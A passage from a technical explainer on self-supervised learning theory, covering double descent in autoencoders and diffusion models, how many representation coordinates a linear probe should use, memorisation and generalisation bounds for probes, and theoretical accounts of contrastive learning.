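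None of this happens in linear autoencoders, according to a theorem in the same paper. The best linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of k units projects each input onto the top k principal components of the training data. Its error on a clean input is the squared length of the input minus the squared length of the projection. Keeping another component cannot shorten the projection, so the error cannot rise with k, however noisy the training data were. Widening the other layers does not change the error. The theorem assumes that the training data span every input dimension, which requires at least as many examples as dimensions. The PCA simulations by Dar and colleagues cover the case of fewer examples.

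The experiments with heavy noise show that double descent can occur in a self-supervised loss, but they are a poor guide to ordinary pretraining. The formulas for the synthetic data imply that a clean test vector is typically less than a fifth as long as a noisy training vector, so the test loss measures how the network treats inputs unlike most of its training data. Photographs in a pretraining set also rarely contain noise 32 times as strong as the picture.

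The reconstruction loss also doesn't always reflect how network size affects a downstream task. Rahimi and colleagues used autoencoders to detect unusual examples in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces described by 40 yes-or-no attributes. The test loss showed no double descent, but medium-sized networks were worse at detection than small or large ones, and small ones were best.

### In diffusion models, more noisy copies push the peak away

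A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. It learns to do this by predicting the heavy random noise added to real images during training, a task much like a denoising autoencoder's. The added noise acts as a label, so an exact fit is again well defined.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks of many sizes on a fixed set of m noisy copies of each of n images. Their theory uses a two-layer network whose first layer has p fixed random features. If an image has d coordinates, the second layer has pd trainable weights, and the noisy copies impose nmd conditions. The theory predicts the double descent peak where these two numbers are equal, at p = nm. With one noisy copy per image, the threshold is p = n, as in ordinary regression.

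Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets, a standard kind of image network, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces. The peak lay roughly where the parameter count equalled nmd, which is about 16.8 million for 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels with 8 noisy copies each. The researchers do not expect this match in general, because the conditions are strongly correlated and a U-Net uses the same weights at many places in an image.

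In practice, engineers draw fresh noise every time the network sees an image, so m is the number of passes through the data. Urfin and colleagues put it at about 2,000 for two well-known diffusion models. For the 50,000 colour images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, an m of 2,000 would put the peak at roughly 300 billion parameters. As m grows without limit, the peak disappears.

Large models can still perform worse than smaller ones when the peak disappears from view. In the theory, the test loss starts to rise at about p = n, however many noisy copies there are, and keeps rising until the peak. Beyond the peak, it falls only to a plateau that is higher than the earlier minimum. A realistic diffusion model can therefore be in the long range where test loss rises with model size, even if the peak is at a size nobody will ever reach.

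Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting. With many noisy copies per image, the training loss comes close to the average over all possible noise on the training images. The function that minimises this average turns noise back into the training images. As in benign overfitting, training therefore favours a solution that predicts well on new noise, but only for images the network has already seen. With a single noisy copy per image, the test loss beyond the peak falls below its earlier minimum. In the theory, the change towards malign overfitting is already visible with two copies.

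Large networks still did best when training included regularisation. A well-chosen penalty on the weights removed the peak in the theory, and early stopping removed it in the experiments, so the test loss fell steadily as network size increased. With early stopping, the generated images also improved as m increased, so fresh noise is useful even though it worsens overfitting when there is no regularisation. These experiments used one dataset and networks much smaller than the best current ones.

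### Do fresh views protect contrastive training?

SimCLR also draws two new alterations of each photograph on every pass, so 500 passes produce 1,000 different views of it. By analogy with diffusion models, fitting all these views should take a far larger network than fitting one fixed pair per photograph, which should move any peak beyond practical network sizes. This is a conjecture, because Urfin and colleagues analyse only diffusion models, and their way of counting conditions does not carry over directly. A view in SimCLR has no fixed target, since rotating all the outputs together leaves the loss unchanged, and many crops of one photograph are so alike that they hardly count as separate conditions.

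If the analogy holds, there is also a danger that the network will memorise its limited set of training photographs. Even with unlimited views of each photograph, a large enough network could lower the loss by recognising the photograph and giving all its views the same output. Fresh views would only stop it from memorising particular crops.

One small experiment shows that contrastive training can overfit. In *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?*, Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) trained a small ResNet with SimCLR for up to 5,000 passes over CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. They used random crops, flips, colour changes and blurring throughout. The loss on the training photographs kept falling, but after about 500 passes the loss on new photographs began to rise.

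To find the cause, they split the loss into two terms:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

The left-hand (matching) term falls as the two views of a photograph become more similar, and the right-hand (spreading) term falls as the outputs spread out. On new photographs, the spreading term kept improving throughout training. The matching term improved briefly, then began to worsen well before the total loss did, as the network became less able to recognise two views of the same photograph. Rabin and colleagues suggest watching the matching term to decide when to stop training.

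We would expect this if the network was learning to recognise its training photographs, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. It also isn't evidence for or against double descent, because the team did not vary the size of the network. They didn't train a probe either, so the representation may not have become any less useful. After all, the networks that matched views best in SimCLR's temperature experiments did not have the best representations.

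### The probe peaks when coordinates equal labels

The probe is a regression or classification on real labels, so the standard theory applies to it much more directly. *Optimal Representation Size* analyses a linear pipeline exactly. Pretraining is PCA on unlabelled data, and the representation of an input is its coordinates along the top k components. The probe is fitted by least squares to n labelled examples not used for the PCA, with the minimum-norm solution if k is larger than n.

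The inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is larger. This special direction may differ between the unlabelled and the labelled data. The labels are a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus noise of variance s. As the numbers of coordinates, components and examples all grow in proportion, the squared error in the fitted weights approaches

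$$\text{missing signal} + \text{leaked signal} + \frac{\min(k/n,\,1)}{|k/n - 1|}\,(s + u)$$

The missing signal is the part of the true weights that the probe cannot recover. It includes everything in the directions PCA discarded and, when k is larger than n, some of the signal in the directions PCA kept.

The special direction usually lies partly among the kept directions and partly among the discarded ones, so the two groups are correlated in the labelled data. Least squares then attributes some of the discarded directions' effect to the kept ones, and this leaked signal distorts the fitted weights.

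The last term is the variance. Here u is the part of the discarded signal that is unrelated to the kept coordinates, so it acts on the probe like extra label noise. The fraction in front determines how strongly the fit amplifies both kinds of noise. For 1,000 labelled examples it takes these values:

| Components kept (k) | k/n | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 9 |
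| 1,100 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 |

The factor grows without limit as k approaches n, where the probe can just fit every label. Its values match the noise errors in the earlier least-squares table, with the representation's coordinates in place of the parameters. A probe can therefore be well below its own threshold even when its encoder has billions of parameters.

If the formula carried over to SimCLR's 2,048 coordinates, the factor would be 0.0016 for a probe trained on all the ImageNet labels, about 0.19 for one trained on 1% of them, and about 42 for one trained on 2,000 labelled examples. An engineer can avoid most of this increase by penalising large weights, as in ridge regression, or by keeping fewer coordinates.

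Some well-known results seem to contradict this peak. Both teams that studied autoencoders cite work by Daniel Gedon and co-workers as evidence that PCA shows no double descent. But Gedon (2023) explains in *No double descent in PCA* that this work concerns the error of a regression on principal components, so it is a result about the probe. In *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024) later proved guarantees for data with a few high-variance directions and found that using principal components prevents the peak. Huang, Hogg and Villar also show that PCA can keep the error from growing without limit for some kinds of data.

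The difference comes from which data determine the components. Least squares amplifies noise along directions in which the labelled inputs barely vary. Standard principal component regression runs PCA on the labelled inputs, so keeping only the top few components removes those directions. If the components come from separate unlabelled data, the labelled inputs may still barely vary along some combination of them, and almost certainly do when k is close to n. Gedon also considers separate pretraining data, but with a fixed number of components, so k does not increase past n. In that setting, more unlabelled data helps only by making the estimated directions more accurate.

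Xu and Hsu (2019) study regression on uncorrelated features, adding them in order of their true variance, which does not depend on the labelled sample. The regression error shows double descent as the number of features grows past the number of examples. Under some conditions, the error is lowest when there are more features than examples.

### How much of the representation should the probe use?

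The best number of components depends on how much data each stage has. Suppose inputs have 10,000 coordinates and the special direction has variance 3 in both datasets. The label is the input's coordinate along that direction plus noise of variance 1, and there are 1,000 labelled examples. The table applies the formulas in *Optimal Representation Size* to a probe that uses only the leading component and to one that uses all 10,000. The errors are mean squared errors on new examples, excluding label noise. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 3.

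| Unlabelled examples | Squared cosine between estimated and true direction | Error with leading component only | Error with all components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.99 |

With 2,500 unlabelled examples or fewer, the leading component is unrelated to the special direction, and a probe that relies on it learns nothing. Above that number, the estimate improves quickly, and a probe on the single component soon has a lower error than one on all 10,000. Pretraining makes no difference to a probe on all 10,000 components, because PCA has then only rotated the data. With 100,000 labelled examples instead of 1,000, that probe's error would fall to 0.11, which is much better than with a single component estimated from 10,000 unlabelled examples but slightly worse than with one estimated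 from 100,000.

The probe should generally keep very few components when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. It should keep nearly all of them when labels are plentiful, and also when both kinds of data are scarce, because PCA then cannot identify which ones matter. When labelled examples are fewer than input coordinates, the error can have one minimum at a small k and another at a large k, so the best k can jump as the amount of data changes.

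Compression helps over a wider range when the labels are noisy, when the special direction stands out strongly, and when the task depends on that direction. The last condition is essential, as the earlier example of the two clouds of points showed.

*Optimal Representation Size* also finds that, over a broad range of settings with moderate to large amounts of unlabelled data, adding one unlabelled example reduces the error more than adding one labelled example does.

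The paper tests these predictions on trained autoencoders. The best bottleneck width for linear autoencoders closely matched the theory. Nonlinear autoencoders behaved similarly when they had enough pretraining data. With too little, they tended to memorise examples and did not recover the principal components, although wide bottlenecks still worked best. The broad pattern also held when the variances fell off gradually instead of one direction's variance standing out.

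A further test used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At each checkpoint, the researchers reduced the model's representations to their top k principal components and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. With 2,000 labelled examples, later checkpoints did best with a smaller k. With more examples, accuracy rose steadily as k increased. Across nine language tasks and two model sizes (70 million and 410 million parameters), corrupting the training labels lowered the best k, as the theory predicts.

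With only about 100 labelled examples, however, the best k was high again, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts that strong compression would work best. *Optimal Representation Size* attributes the high k to a weak match between the task and the directions of greatest variance. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the amounts of data alone do not determine how far to compress a real representation. The tests on language models also concern the best representation size, so they support that part of the theory more than the predicted peak at k = n.

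## Why does a linear probe generalise when the encoder could have memorised the data?

*Optimal Representation Size* assumes that the probe's labelled examples played no part in pretraining. The standard ImageNet test breaks this assumption, because engineers pretrain the encoder on the training photographs and train the probe on the same photographs with their labels. An encoder with millions of parameters could have memorised these photographs and might encode them differently from new ones. If so, the probe's accuracy on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new photographs.

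If the labelled photographs were new to the encoder, it would be a fixed function, and an ordinary bound for linear classifiers would apply. *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) gives a bound for the harder case, in which the encoder and the probe are trained on the same photographs. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the encoder or on the pretraining loss. The main idea is that the encoder never receives labels, so only the probe can memorise wrong ones. But the bound is useful only if the encoder treats new photographs much like old ones, which the theorem does not prove.

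### Measuring memorisation with wrong labels

The argument compares ordinary training with a noisy-label experiment, in which each training label is replaced, with probability η, by one drawn at random from all the classes. Bansal and colleagues use a small η, such as 5%, whereas Zhang and colleagues randomised every label. The encoder is trained only on the inputs, which don't change, so it stays the same. A new probe is trained on the altered labels, and its accuracy is measured against the true ones. The argument uses four accuracies, shown here with made-up values.

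| Accuracy | Labels used to train the probe | Examples used to measure accuracy | Made-up value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | true | all training examples | 82% |
| T_η | some replaced | all training examples | 81% |
| W_η | some replaced | training examples with a wrong label | 79% |
| S | true | new examples | 80% |

The generalisation gap is T − S, which splits into three parts:

$$T - S = \underbrace{(T - T_\eta)}_{\text{robustness}} + \underbrace{(T_\eta - W_\eta)}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{(W_\eta - S)}_{\text{rationality}}$$

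The robustness gap is the accuracy lost by adding label noise. The memorisation gap is how much worse the probe does on the mislabelled examples than on the training set as a whole. If the probe had memorised every label, it would get all the mislabelled examples wrong, and W_η, its accuracy on those examples, would be zero.

The rationality gap compares the probe's accuracy on mislabelled training examples with its accuracy on new ones. Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" in the training set. The probe should be no more likely to recognise the dog than if the photograph had been left out. Bansal and colleagues call a training procedure irrational if including examples with wrong labels gives clearly better accuracy on them than leaving them out.

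With the made-up values, the three gaps are 1, 2 and −1 points, which add up to the generalisation gap of 2. Bansal and colleagues count a negative rationality gap as zero, so their upper bound is 3. The sum and the bound follow from arithmetic alone, so they hold for any training procedure, including ordinary training on labels. The theorem bounds the memorisation gap.

### Why a simple probe cannot memorise much

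For n training examples, the theorem states that

$$T_\eta - W_\eta \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where C measures the complexity of the probe's training and leaves out the encoder. To define C, number the classes and pick a training example at random. Let N be the error in its label (the given label minus the true one, counting round in a circle), and let D be the error in the probe's prediction (the prediction minus the true label). Then C = n · I(D; N). The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, measured here in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the probe's errors have nothing to do with the errors in the labels, C is zero.

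For the proof, let A be 1 if the probe predicts the example's true label and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be 1 if the given label is wrong and 0 if it is right. If A and B were independent, the probe would do equally well on correctly labelled and mislabelled examples, and there would be no memorisation gap. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far they can be from independence:

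$$\left| P(A{=}1, B{=}1) - P(A{=}1)\,P(B{=}1) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(A;B)}{2}}$$

We then divide both sides by P(B=1), which the proof takes to be η. The left-hand side becomes the difference between W_η = P(A=1 | B=1) and T_η = P(A=1), so the memorisation gap is at most the square root divided by η. A depends only on whether D is zero, and B only on whether N is zero. Discarding detail can't increase mutual information, so I(A; B) is at most I(D; N), which equals C/n. Substituting this bound gives the theorem.

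The step that sets P(B=1) to η is slightly wrong. With ten classes, a randomly drawn label is right one time in ten, so only 4.5% of the labels are wrong when η is 5%. The bound should therefore be about 11% larger, which doesn't affect the argument.

Pretraining without labels keeps C small. The representations are fixed before anyone adds the noise, so the wrong labels can affect predictions only through the probe's weights. If the probe takes K bits to describe, it can hold at most K bits of information about all the labels together, and C is at most K ln 2. If training also adjusted the encoder to fit the labels, millions of other weights could store them, and this limit would be useless.

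### How small does C have to be?

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and η = 0.05, guaranteeing a memorisation gap of at most ten percentage points requires C to be at most 2.5 nats, which is less than four bits of information in total about the 50,000 labels.

Counting the probe's weights does not give a bound close to this. A probe that maps 2,048 coordinates to ten classes has 20,480 weights. Even at one bit per weight, C could be as high as 14,200 nats and the bound would be about 7.5, which is vacuous. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 280 million labelled images.

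The factor 1/η accounts for much of this weakness. If the encoder had never seen the labelled images, the description-length bound that Wilson uses would limit the same probe's generalisation gap to about 0.38. Reusing the images makes the guarantee 20 times weaker, even before adding the robustness and rationality gaps. Raising η would reduce the factor, but the added noise would also lower the probe's training accuracy and so increase the robustness gap.

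The useful bounds therefore depend on a measured C. Bansal and colleagues estimate it by training probes on noisy labels and checking how closely prediction errors follow label errors. But the same runs give the memorisation gap directly, so the theorem isn't needed to find its size.

The theorem can also greatly overstate the gap. Suppose 5% of the 50,000 labels are wrong, and the probe is right on 80% of all training examples but only 70% of the mislabelled ones. The memorisation gap is then 10 points, but the bound is at least 55 points, because A and B share about 0.0015 nats of information, which makes C at least 75. The theorem is more useful for explaining why probes memorise few labels than as a practical guarantee.

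### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues tested a range of pretrained encoders, including SimCLR, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and summarise the results in a blog post, *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* The robustness and rationality gaps were always small, and the sum of the three measured gaps was usually close to the true generalisation gap.

The bound based on C was much looser, though often not vacuous. It was about 4% for one model on CIFAR-10, but that model's test accuracy was only 67%. On ImageNet, limited computing power meant the bound was evaluated for only two models, and the reported value was about 48%. For a probe with 75% training accuracy, a gap of 48 points would still leave 27% accuracy on new images, which is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes but doesn't explain why real probes do so much better.

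Bansal and colleagues also trained linear probes on completely random CIFAR-10 labels. The probes matched only about 15–25% of the labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The network trained by Zhang and colleagues matched all of its random labels. This is direct evidence that the probe's limited capacity prevents it from memorising, at least when there are many more labels than coordinates.

Adding more altered copies of each training image shrank the robustness and memorisation gaps, but the rationality gap grew because the altered training images became less like the unaltered test images.

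### An encoder that breaks the assumption

Bansal and colleagues use a counterexample to show why the rationality gap can't be ignored. Without using labels, an encoder could store the training images and produce useful representations of them, but output zero for every image it has not seen.

In the made-up example, T, T_η and W_η would stay at 82%, 81% and 79%, because all three use training images. But the probe would receive the same zero vector for every new image and always give the same answer. With ten equally common classes, S would fall to 10%. The generalisation gap would be 72 points, 69 of them from the rationality gap. The theorem would still hold and the memorisation gap would still be 2 points, even though the classifier would do no better than chance on new images.

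So the claim that pretraining produces encoders that handle new images well has to come from the assumption that the rationality gap is small, not from the theorem.

Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that when the rationality gap is large, accuracy on new images is easy to improve. A new image can be classified by adding it to the training set with a random label, adding noise to the other labels, and repeating both pretraining and probing. The new image is then like any other training image with a replaced label, so the probe classifies it with accuracy close to W_η instead of S. For the encoder that outputs zero, this would raise accuracy on new images from 10% to about 79%.

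The improvement would require retraining everything for each new image. More importantly, being able to improve a procedure doesn't mean that the procedures engineers use have small gaps. The evidence that they do is experimental, and Bansal and colleagues list rigorous bounds on robustness and rationality among their open problems.

### Real encoders do memorise images

Researchers have since found that real encoders treat their training images somewhat differently from new ones, though far less so than in the counterexample. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) split ImageNet into three separate parts and trained one model on each of two of them. They then took a crop of the background from a training photograph, with none of the main object in it. To guess the object, they looked up the photographs in the third part whose outputs were most similar to the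 crop's.

A model can sometimes guess the bird in a photograph from the water around it without having memorised anything, since water often appears with waterbirds. Meehan and colleagues allowed for this by comparing a model trained on the photograph with one that was not. In one case, a patch of water from a training photograph was enough to recover the black swan in it, while a patch of water from a test photograph indicated only some kind of waterbird.

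This memorisation occurred even when the training set was half of ImageNet. It could also keep increasing with longer training while a linear probe showed no sign of more overfitting. However, most of the measurements used the output of the projection head, which engineers discard, so they don't show how much the encoder had memorised.

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, measured memorisation in the encoder's own representations. For each image x, they used the score

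$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x') - g(x'') \rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x') - f(x'') \rVert$$

where x′ and x″ are random views of x, f is an encoder trained on x, and g is an encoder trained without it. The score is high if training on an image brings its views much closer together than they would otherwise be. On CIFAR-10, the two encoders shared 40,000 training images, and each also had 5,000 images that the other lacked.

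Wang and colleagues found high memorisation scores for a significant fraction of images, especially unusual ones, even though the images were strongly altered during training. Encoders that memorised more also did better on downstream tasks, including those with different kinds of images, and they concluded that memorisation is essential for good generalisation. However, the unusual images may themselves teach the encoder something useful about rare cases, and this effect is difficult to separate from any benefit of memorisation.

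These findings are compatible with the theorem by Bansal and colleagues, which holds however many images the encoder has memorised. An encoder's memorising a photograph of a dog doesn't help the probe memorise that someone labelled it "cat". Memorising images harms the probe's generalisation only if the probe relies on features that the encoder produces for its training images but not for new ones.

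### Where the errors of real models come from

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, measured how much this costs in practice. They evaluated 169 pretrained image encoders on ImageNet and split each probe's test error into four parts:

- **Approximation error** is the training error of a network with the same architecture trained on the labels.
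- **Usability error** is the extra error of a linear probe on its own training images.
- **Probe generalisation error** is the further increase when the probe is tested on 50,000 images that the encoder saw in pretraining but the probe did not.
- **Encoder generalisation error** is the final increase on test images that are new to both.

For a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, the error rises from 0.85% to 1.43%, then to 23.28% and finally to 26.26%. The table gives the differences between successive errors for several encoders, in percentage points. Encoders marked ViT are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

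| Encoder | Pretraining task | Approximation | Usability | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet, ResNet-50 | predict how far an image has been rotated | 0.85 | 36.22 | 21.71 | 0.19 | 58.96 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | match views | 0.85 | 9.07 | 17.84 | 4.97 | 32.72 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | match views | 0.85 | 0.58 | 21.85 | 2.98 | 26.26 |
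| MAE, ViT-B16 | fill in hidden patches | 1.00 | 20.42 | 9.46 | 3.12 | 34.00 |
| SwAV, wide ResNet-50 | predict clusters | 0.00 | 0.24 | 19.85 | 3.67 | 23.76 |
| MSN, ViT-L16 | predict clusters | 0.55 | 4.54 | 12.60 | 7.96 | 25.66 |

An encoder that output zero on unseen images would have a very large encoder generalisation error. For most of the real encoders, this error is about 3 points, so whether the encoder saw an image in pretraining makes only a modest difference to the probe. This is good evidence that ordinary pretraining does not behave like the counterexample, at least when the new images come from the same source. The method can't test other sources because it requires the probe's training images to be among those used in pretraining.

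Most of the generalisation error comes from the probe, although the encoder is far more complex. Dubois and colleagues find this surprising and suggest it could be due to overparameterisation, but leave the question for further study.

The large probe errors are consistent with the small gaps that Bansal and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. Bansal and colleagues compared the training and test accuracy of the same probe. Dubois and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step and, when measuring training error, chose the settings that fitted the training images best. Their probe generalisation error therefore includes overfitting that an engineer would normally avoid by choosing settings on held-out images.

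### A small gap does not make a good classifier

The generalisation gap also doesn't explain why a probe has high training accuracy. In the earlier example of the two clouds of points, the probe had almost no gap, but its accuracy was no better than chance. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a good representation.

Usability error measures this missing part. RotNet and MoCo v3 use the same architecture, but their usability errors are 36.22 and 0.58 points. Usability was once the largest source of error, but probe generalisation has since overtaken it. Dubois and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in usability between 2016 and 2019 to advances in contrastive learning. A low reconstruction loss does not ensure a low usability error, as the masked autoencoder MAE shows. Its representation may retain nearly everything about an image, but not in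 a form that a linear probe can use.

Larger encoders tended to have lower usability error, but size had no clear effect on either kind of generalisation error. This fits the theorem by Bansal and colleagues, in which the encoder's size does not matter. But Dubois and colleagues pretrained only 14 of the encoders themselves and estimated most effects statistically from models that differed in many ways, so the result doesn't establish cause and effect.

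The number of coordinates in the representation had a clearer effect. More coordinates usually lowered the usability error but raised the probe generalisation error, as expected if they let the probe fit the training labels more closely. Dubois and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer pretrained with MUGS, by reading out 384 coordinates instead of 1,536. With all the ImageNet labels, accuracy barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.0%. With three labelled images per class, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 57.9%.

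The ranking of encoders can depend on the balance between the two errors. The wide SwAV network in the table beats MSN by 76% to 74% with all the labels, but loses by 37% to 63% with three images per class.

Dubois and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula that predicts the test error from the four parts and the number of labels n. If N is the number of labels used to measure the parts, the formula is

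$$\text{error} \approx a + e + 0.49\,u + (0.51\,u + p)\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)^{0.15}$$

where a, u, p and e are the approximation, usability, probe generalisation and encoder generalisation errors. With 1% of the labels, the last factor is about 2. For MoCo v3, the formula predicts an error of 48.3%, compared with a measured 44.5%. Across label settings left out of the fit, it explained 94% of the variation in error, while a standard scaling law explained 31%. The four parts therefore contain useful information about how an encoder will perform with fewer labels, but they don't explain why a pretraining task produces a low usability error.

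### Later bounds

Later theory covers some of what Bansal and colleagues had to assume. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (2023) studies how many examples the contrastive stage needs. It finds that classical learning bounds, usually vacuous for large networks, can predict experimental results well in this setting. *The SSL Interplay* (2023) analyses generalisation on both the pretraining and the downstream task, in a simplified setting that allows exact calculations.

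*Augmentation Alone Leads to Generalization* (Zhai et al.) proves bounds that hold for any encoder and cover both pretraining and the downstream task. It treats pretraining as approximating functions in a space determined only by the augmentations, and the downstream task as regression in that space. The bounds use a measure of the augmentations' complexity in place of the network's complexity. Unlike the bound by Bansal and colleagues, they relate downstream performance to the choice of augmentations.

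## Why should matching two views of an image help to classify it?

SimCLR's loss depends only on which views come from the same photograph. A theorem showing that a low loss implies a good linear probe must therefore assume something about how views relate to classes. Theorists have mainly used two approaches. One treats the two views as independent samples from the same hidden class. The other treats photographs as links between views and assumes that few links cross from one class to another. Both apply the loss directly to the representation, without a projection head, and include little about the network that computes it. Critics consider the lack of detail about the network a serious omission.

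### Two views as independent samples of a class

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the data come from latent classes, which exist in the world but are hidden from the training program. To make a training example, pick two classes c and c′ independently at random. Then draw x and x⁺ independently from c, and draw x⁻ from c′. The contrastive loss is

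$$L_{con} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+) - f(x^-))\big)\right], \qquad \ell(v) = \log_2(1 + e^{-v})$$

Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is SimCLR's loss with one wrong candidate, a temperature of 1 and no rescaling to unit length.

Now hold x and the two classes fixed, and average over x⁺ and x⁻. Because ℓ is convex, Jensen's inequality says that the average of ℓ is at least the value of ℓ at the average. The average of f(x⁺) is the mean representation of class c, written μ_c, so

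$$L_{con} \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x)\cdot(\mu_c - \mu_{c'})\big)\right]$$

When c and c′ are different classes, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that scores each class by f(x)·μ and has to tell c from c′. This mean classifier is a linear probe whose weights are the class averages. When c and c′ are the same class, the means cancel and the loss is ℓ(0) = 1. Let q be the chance that the two classes coincide, and L_mean the mean classifier's average loss over pairs of different classes. Then

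$$L_{con} \ge (1-q)\,L_{mean} + q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_{mean} \le \frac{L_{con} - q}{1 - q}$$

With ten equally common classes, q is 0.1, and a contrastive loss of 0.4 guarantees a mean-classifier loss of at most 0.33. The best linear probe does at least as well. The inequality holds for any encoder because a random member of a class is a noisy substitute for the class average, and matching x to the average is easier than matching it to the substitute.

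L_con is hard to make small because x⁻ sometimes comes from the same class as x, and training then pushes apart two inputs that the probe must put in the same class. The average loss on these collisions is at least 1, and it can be much larger if the representation spreads out within each class. Arora and colleagues prove that training finds a good encoder if some available encoder both separates the classes and keeps each one compact. The penalty for spread is proportional to q/(1 − q), so it shrinks as the number of classes grows.

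An encoder can separate the classes perfectly and still have a high contrastive loss. Suppose it maps the two inputs of one class to (1, 3) and (1, −3), and those of the other class to (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The first coordinate separates the classes. But with the hinge loss, which is 1 − v for v below 1 and zero otherwise, the contrastive loss is 4.75, mostly because of the large and irrelevant second coordinate. An encoder that maps everything to zero has a loss of 1, so minimising the loss would favour it. Arora and colleagues give a similar example and show that extra wrong candidates can make the problem worse. In their experiments, adding more candidates stopped helping after a point.

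Those experiments used labels to choose matching pairs from the same class, so the independence assumption held by design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the mean classifier chose correctly between two classes 92.0% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a network trained on labels. The theorem covers such small tasks on average, which are fairly easy. On all 100 classes at once, the probe scored only 36.9%, compared with 69.9% for the mean classifier on the label-trained network.

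Real views fit the assumption badly. Two crops of one photograph may share the same dog, lawn and lighting, which two independent photographs of dogs would not. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by making the latent classes narrow, such as one specific type of car. This brings the views closer to independence, but the theorem's downstream tasks are to distinguish those same classes, so the tasks become narrower too. In the extreme case where every photograph is its own class, the assumption holds exactly, but the theorem shows only that the encoder can tell photographs apart.

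### Independence also helps prediction tasks

Lee and co-workers (2020) used the same kind of assumption for pretraining tasks that predict one part of an input from another. Suppose the parts x₁ and x₂ are independent once the class Y is known. The prediction of x₂ with the lowest squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1] = \sum_y P(Y = y \mid x_1)\;\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid Y = y]$$

The prediction depends on x₁ only through the class probabilities. If the class averages of x₂ are linearly independent, a linear function of the prediction recovers those probabilities, which are all an ideal classifier needs. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) report in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* that Lee and co-workers also proved versions for approximate independence and for extra hidden variables.

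HaoChen and colleagues object that this doesn't help when the two views are nearly identical. If x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise, the best prediction is almost a copy of x₁, which makes the image's class no easier to identify. The assumption is easier to accept for text. *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020) considers documents generated from hidden topics, where two halves of a document may share little except their topics.

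### Photographs as links between views

HaoChen and colleagues do not assume independence. In their augmentation graph, every possible view is a node, and the weight of the link between two nodes is the chance that a random photograph produces both as its pair of views. Two very different bulldogs may never share a view, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. A photograph of a cat and one of a dog should rarely produce the same view.

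As an example, take a graph with six views, where views 1 to 3 show cats and views 4 to 6 show dogs. Each photograph can produce two views with equal probability, and SimCLR draws twice, so it can get the same view both times. Ordinary cat photographs produce views 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3, and ordinary dog photographs produce views 4 and 5, 5 and 6, or 4 and 6. These six kinds are equally common and make up 90% of the data. The other 10% are ambiguous photographs, divided equally among the pairs 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Half of each ambiguous kind are cats and half are dogs. The table gives the probability of each second view, given the first.

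| First view | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.5 |

HaoChen and colleagues replace SimCLR's loss with a similar one that is easier to analyse, the spectral contrastive loss:

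$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\big)^2\right]$$

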